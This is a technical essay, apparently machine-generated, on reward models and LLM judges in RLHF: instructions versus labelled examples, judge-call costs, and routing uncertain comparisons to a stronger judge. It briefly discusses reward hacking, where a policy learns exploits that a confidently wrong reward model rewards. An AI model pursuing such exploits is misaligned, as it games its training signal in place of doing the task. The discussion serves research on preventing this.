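Examples are convenient when they already exist, for instance because a user has been choosing between responses for months, but they are slow to produce otherwise. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that every label requires the user to read and compare responses, so histories stay short. Writing an instruction such as "keep it to two sentences" takes less time than labelling one pair.

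Examples also take up far more space than instructions. For the harmlessness part of the HHH benchmark, Pitis and colleagues used a 12-word criterion: "The response refuses to acknowledge or engage with harmful requests or content." ICRM's reversal tests, which include that benchmark, used up to 64 pairs of responses. ICRM's training inputs were limited to 16,384 tokens, which would leave 256 tokens for each of 64 examples, including the prompt and both responses. The extra computation is manageable if many responses are judged with the same examples, because the model can process the examples once and reuse the result. Reuse saves less if each user has a different set.

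The bigger drawback is that examples are hard to audit. Suppose a company wants short answers and labels the shorter answer as better in 20 pairs, but the short answers also happen to have no bullet points. The reward model might learn to penalise bullet points, and nobody would discover this by reading the examples. Fixing it would take new pairs in which the preferred short answer has bullet points and the long one doesn't, whereas a developer can clarify a vague written criterion by adding a few words. P-TTT is even harder to audit because it stores the standard as changes to weights, although the formula lets a developer estimate how much each example contributed to a score.

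Examples are better than instructions for specifying how much one quality should count against another. Hong and colleagues combined examples in which a harmless request should be answered and examples in which a harmful request should be refused. As the share of harmless requests rose, ICRM became more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on harmful ones. A developer could set the balance by adjusting that share, while an instruction such as "be slightly more permissive" doesn't specify an amount.

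A user can also write a criterion and check it against a few labelled pairs. If the reward model's verdicts under the criterion contradict the labels, either the criterion leaves something out or the model isn't following it, and the user can read the mismatched pairs to find out which.

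## Sending only uncertain comparisons to a judge

The designs so far try to make one model serve as both reward model and judge. A developer can instead keep both, using a reward model that needs little compute for most comparisons and calling a strong judge only when the reward model is unsure. The main reason to do this is the large number of calls that a training step needs.

### Calls per training step

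Suppose each step has 128 prompts with 16 responses each. The last column assumes 100-token prompts, 500-token responses and 20-token criteria, and leaves out the judge's standing instructions.

| Method | Calls per step | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 128 × 16 = 2,048 | 1.2 million |
| Pairwise, both orders | 128 × 16 × 15 = 30,720 | 33.8 million |
| Listwise | 128 | 1.0 million |
| Ten-criterion rubric, one criterion per call | 2,048 × 10 = 20,480 | 12.7 million |

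Listwise ranking needs a sixteenth as many calls as pointwise scoring but processes nearly as much text, because every response must still appear in the input. Comparing each response with one fixed reference, as NVIDIA now does, reduces the number of pairwise calls to 4,096, counting both orders. The survey by Liu and colleagues multiplies such figures by the number of training steps, so a thousand steps of full pairwise comparison would take 30.7 million calls.

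Batching judge calls reduces waiting time more than it reduces total computation. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a small probe, built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an eight-billion-parameter generative judge. Judging took 89,912 seconds with the generative judge and 8,390 with the probe. Using the probe sped up the training run by less than that ratio, because the judge calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate responses and update its weights.

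Putting the criterion last, as NVIDIA's yes/no model does, lets prompts share their opening text, which cuts the reading for the rubric from 12.7 million tokens to about 1.6 million. But it doesn't reduce how much the model writes, and writing usually takes longer than reading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, found that an eight-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give a bare verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first. NVIDIA's two yes/no models differed in speed by a factor of at least 100. Dropping the reasoning altogether lowered the average accuracy of Wu and colleagues' model from 84.2% to 77.6%, so it makes sense to save the reasoning for comparisons that need it.

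### Measuring how unfamiliar a comparison is

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system for policy training. Their reward model reads two responses together and outputs the difference in reward between them. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

A reward model can be unsure because the two responses are about equally good, or because it has seen little like them in training. A stronger judge can't do much about a genuine tie, so Xu and colleagues send comparisons to the judge only for unfamiliarity. To measure it, they convert the model's last hidden state into a list of 4,096 random features, φ, and compute

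u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), with Σ = (τI + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The sum runs over the training pairs, qᵢ is the model's predicted probability for pair i, and λ and τ are constants. The value of u gets smaller as more training pairs have features like φ, down to a minimum of 1. The method, called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process), needs only one model and one pass per input.

As a toy example, suppose the only feature always equals 1, every qᵢ is 0.5, λ is 10 as in the paper, and τ is close to zero. After 100 training pairs, Σ is 1/25 and u is √1.4 ≈ 1.18. After 50 pairs, u is √1.8 ≈ 1.34. With a threshold of 1.30, the reward model trained on 100 pairs would handle the comparison itself, while the one trained on 50 would send it to the judge.

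Xu and colleagues chose a pairwise model because an ordinary reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Two equally good reward models can give the same response very different scores, so disagreement between them doesn't show real uncertainty. But subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels the arbitrary constant, so the argument doesn't rule out measuring uncertainty in the difference between two ordinary scores. That would take less compute for large groups. With 16 responses per prompt, the pairwise reward model has to make all 30,720 passes in the table, although it generates no text.

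### From a verdict to a reward

When u is above the threshold, the system discards the reward model's estimate and calls DeepSeek-R1. The judge's prompt lists six criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety) and allows a tie. The system converts a win into a reward difference of +2 (88% confidence), a loss into −2 and a tie into 0.

The differences feed into RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. For K responses, the advantage of response i is

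Aᵢ = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over the other responses j,

where dᵢⱼ is the estimated reward difference between i and j. No response needs a score of its own.

Suppose the reward model puts response A ahead of B by 0.3, ahead of C by 0.6 and ahead of D by 0.9. A's advantage is the average of these leads, 0.6, and B's is 0.2. If the system sends only the comparison of A with B to the judge, and B wins, A's lead of 0.3 over B is replaced by −2. A's advantage becomes (−2 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 ≈ −0.17 and B's becomes (2 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.97, so training now discourages A instead of reinforcing it. The verdict has the same weight whether B was slightly better or far better.

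In the policy training runs, each batch had 256 prompts with four responses each, which makes 1,536 pairs. Between 6% and 18% of the pairs went to the judge, or about 92 to 276 requests per batch. The hosted judge accepted 200 requests a minute, so judging every pair would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch. The request counts imply that the judge saw each pair in only one order, so its position bias could affect the reward.

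### Against random routing

To test whether the uncertainty estimate was useful, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
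| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending a random 44.1% of comparisons to the judge brought 45% of the improvement available from judging all of them. Choosing the same number by uncertainty brought 69%. The uncertainty estimate is helpful but far from precise, and a poster by Xu and colleagues reports its correlation with accuracy as −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench.

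DeepSeek-R1 took longer per call on uncertain comparisons than on random ones. On RewardBench, it took 540 seconds for 719 uncertain comparisons and 541 seconds for 1,270 random ones. In about the same time, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% and random routing 89.1%, a lead of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points when both used the same number of calls.

The evidence from policy training is weaker. These are win rates on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

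| Approximate share sent to judge | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Uncertainty routing scores higher every time, but each figure has a confidence interval of about two points either way. Two of the three random runs did worse than using no judge, which suggests the noise is as large as the effect. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the judge on every comparison, so it's unclear how much there was to gain. The runs also lasted only about 76 batches, so they provide little evidence about whether routing prevents reward hacking, which often became severe only after hundreds of steps in the studies of prompted judges.

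*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds an uncertainty estimate into GRPO to make training more stable, without calling a judge.

### Two speeds in one model

Two follow-ups from 2026 drop the external judge and have the same model reason when its quick verdict is uncertain. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model first answers A or B in one token. If the log probabilities of the two answers differ by at least 5, making one at least about 148 times as likely as the other, the verdict stands. Otherwise the model reconsiders in writing. Training uses two copies of each example, with the first answer forced to be A in one and B in the other, so that the model practises correcting wrong verdicts.

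CAMEL scored 74.8% on RM-Bench with quick verdicts alone, 84.2% when it always reconsidered, and 81.9% when it reconsidered only if its confidence was below the threshold. Unlike Xu and colleagues' measure, CAMEL's also flags closely matched responses for reconsideration, even when the model has seen many similar pairs.

Wu and colleagues' model works in much the same way but also checks how much probability goes to words other than A and B. Across three benchmarks, its quick verdicts contained 1,523 errors that reasoning would have fixed, and the model went on to reason in 1,459 (95.8%) of those cases. But it reasoned in 61% of all comparisons and saved only 22.5% of the tokens. On JudgeBench, where most comparisons are hard, it saved 6.2%.

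Sending a low-confidence verdict to a stronger judge isn't always worthwhile. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a judge is wrong from how much a stronger judge would improve the result. When a system could check a quarter of its cases, choosing them by the gap between scores achieved only 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the judge for a confidence interval with each score, and checking the cases with the widest intervals, achieved 26%.

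### GPT-6 as the stronger judge

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested sending uncertain comparisons to a much stronger second judge, GPT-6 Astra. Their first judge was usually JEV, a commercial model that reads written instructions and returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. They accepted JEV's verdict when its probability, averaged over both orders of the two responses, was at least 0.9. They also tried other first judges, including Skywork's newer scalar reward model, whose verdict they accepted when its scores for the two responses differed by at least 4.

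The accuracy columns show the difference in percentage points from using GPT-6 alone. The cost columns show fees as a share of GPT-6's fees, excluding the cost of running open models locally.

| First stage | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench cost | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | +1.3 | 27% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | 62% | −0.7 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.2 | 16% | −7.4 | 39% |
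| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | +2.8 | 22% | −6.7 | 66% |

The combination can beat GPT-6 because the Skywork model is sometimes right on easy pairs where GPT-6 is wrong. On JudgeBench, which is harder, the Skywork model was often wrong with high confidence. The system accepted its verdict on about 91 of the 270 pairs, and the loss of 6.7 points means that at least 18 of those verdicts (about 20%) were wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the error rate at a score gap of 4 should be at most 2%.

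Part of the problem is that Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. For a later live test on two new sets of questions, they chose thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set and a stricter rule that allowed for the small sample. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on 570 pairs, but sent 74% of them to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

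A second opinion also fails when both models make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines JEV's most confident errors on rubric criteria. Other language models repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of the labels may be wrong, but if the errors are real, sending these cases to one of those models would correct almost none of them.

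### When the default is confident and the criterion disagrees

In Xu and colleagues' system, the criteria appear only in the judge's prompt. If a developer edits them to favour short answers, the reward model's estimates and uncertainty stay the same. The system therefore sends the judge the same comparisons as before, and the reward model still scores the rest by the old standard.

Suppose a company wants two-sentence answers, but the reward model learned from people who preferred detail. Given a short answer and a familiar kind of long one, the reward model would confidently pick the long one, so the system would never send the pair to the judge. This is an inference from the design rather than a tested result, because Xu and colleagues used the same six criteria throughout, and Wu and colleagues list judging by criteria among the things their model doesn't yet do.

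Suppose the judge follows the criterion perfectly and the router picks comparisons without regard to it. If the router sent 18.3% of comparisons to the judge, the highest share in Xu and colleagues' policy training, the system would score 59% on a balanced reversal test, because the reward model would get only half of the rest right. Reaching 90% would require sending 80% of comparisons to the judge, so routing would avoid only a fifth of the judge calls.

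The closest direct evidence concerns style. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues found that when the wrong answer was more elaborate, 7.9% of the verdicts JEV gave with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.99, the combined system matched GPT-6 on the hard pairs, but it had to send 76% of them to the judge. In these pairs the default preference conflicts with correctness rather than with a user's criterion, but the failure is of the same kind.

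Policy training could make this problem worse. The judge can correct an exploit only when the reward model is uncertain about it, so the policy would tend to learn exploits that the reward model confidently rewards. This is also an inference, and a long training run with routing would test it.

One remedy is to use an instructable scalar model, such as CARM or NVIDIA's yes/no model, as the first stage and give it the criterion too. Its confidence would then at least refer to the right standard, though nobody seems to have tested such a model with a router. Another is to set the threshold as Li and colleagues did in their live test, using about 100 pairs labelled by the user's standard. If the reward model is confidently wrong by that standard, no threshold passes, and their rule sends every comparison to the judge. The company would then pay for the judge every time, but would get judgments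 by the standard it asked for. It would also need new labels whenever the criterion changed substantially.
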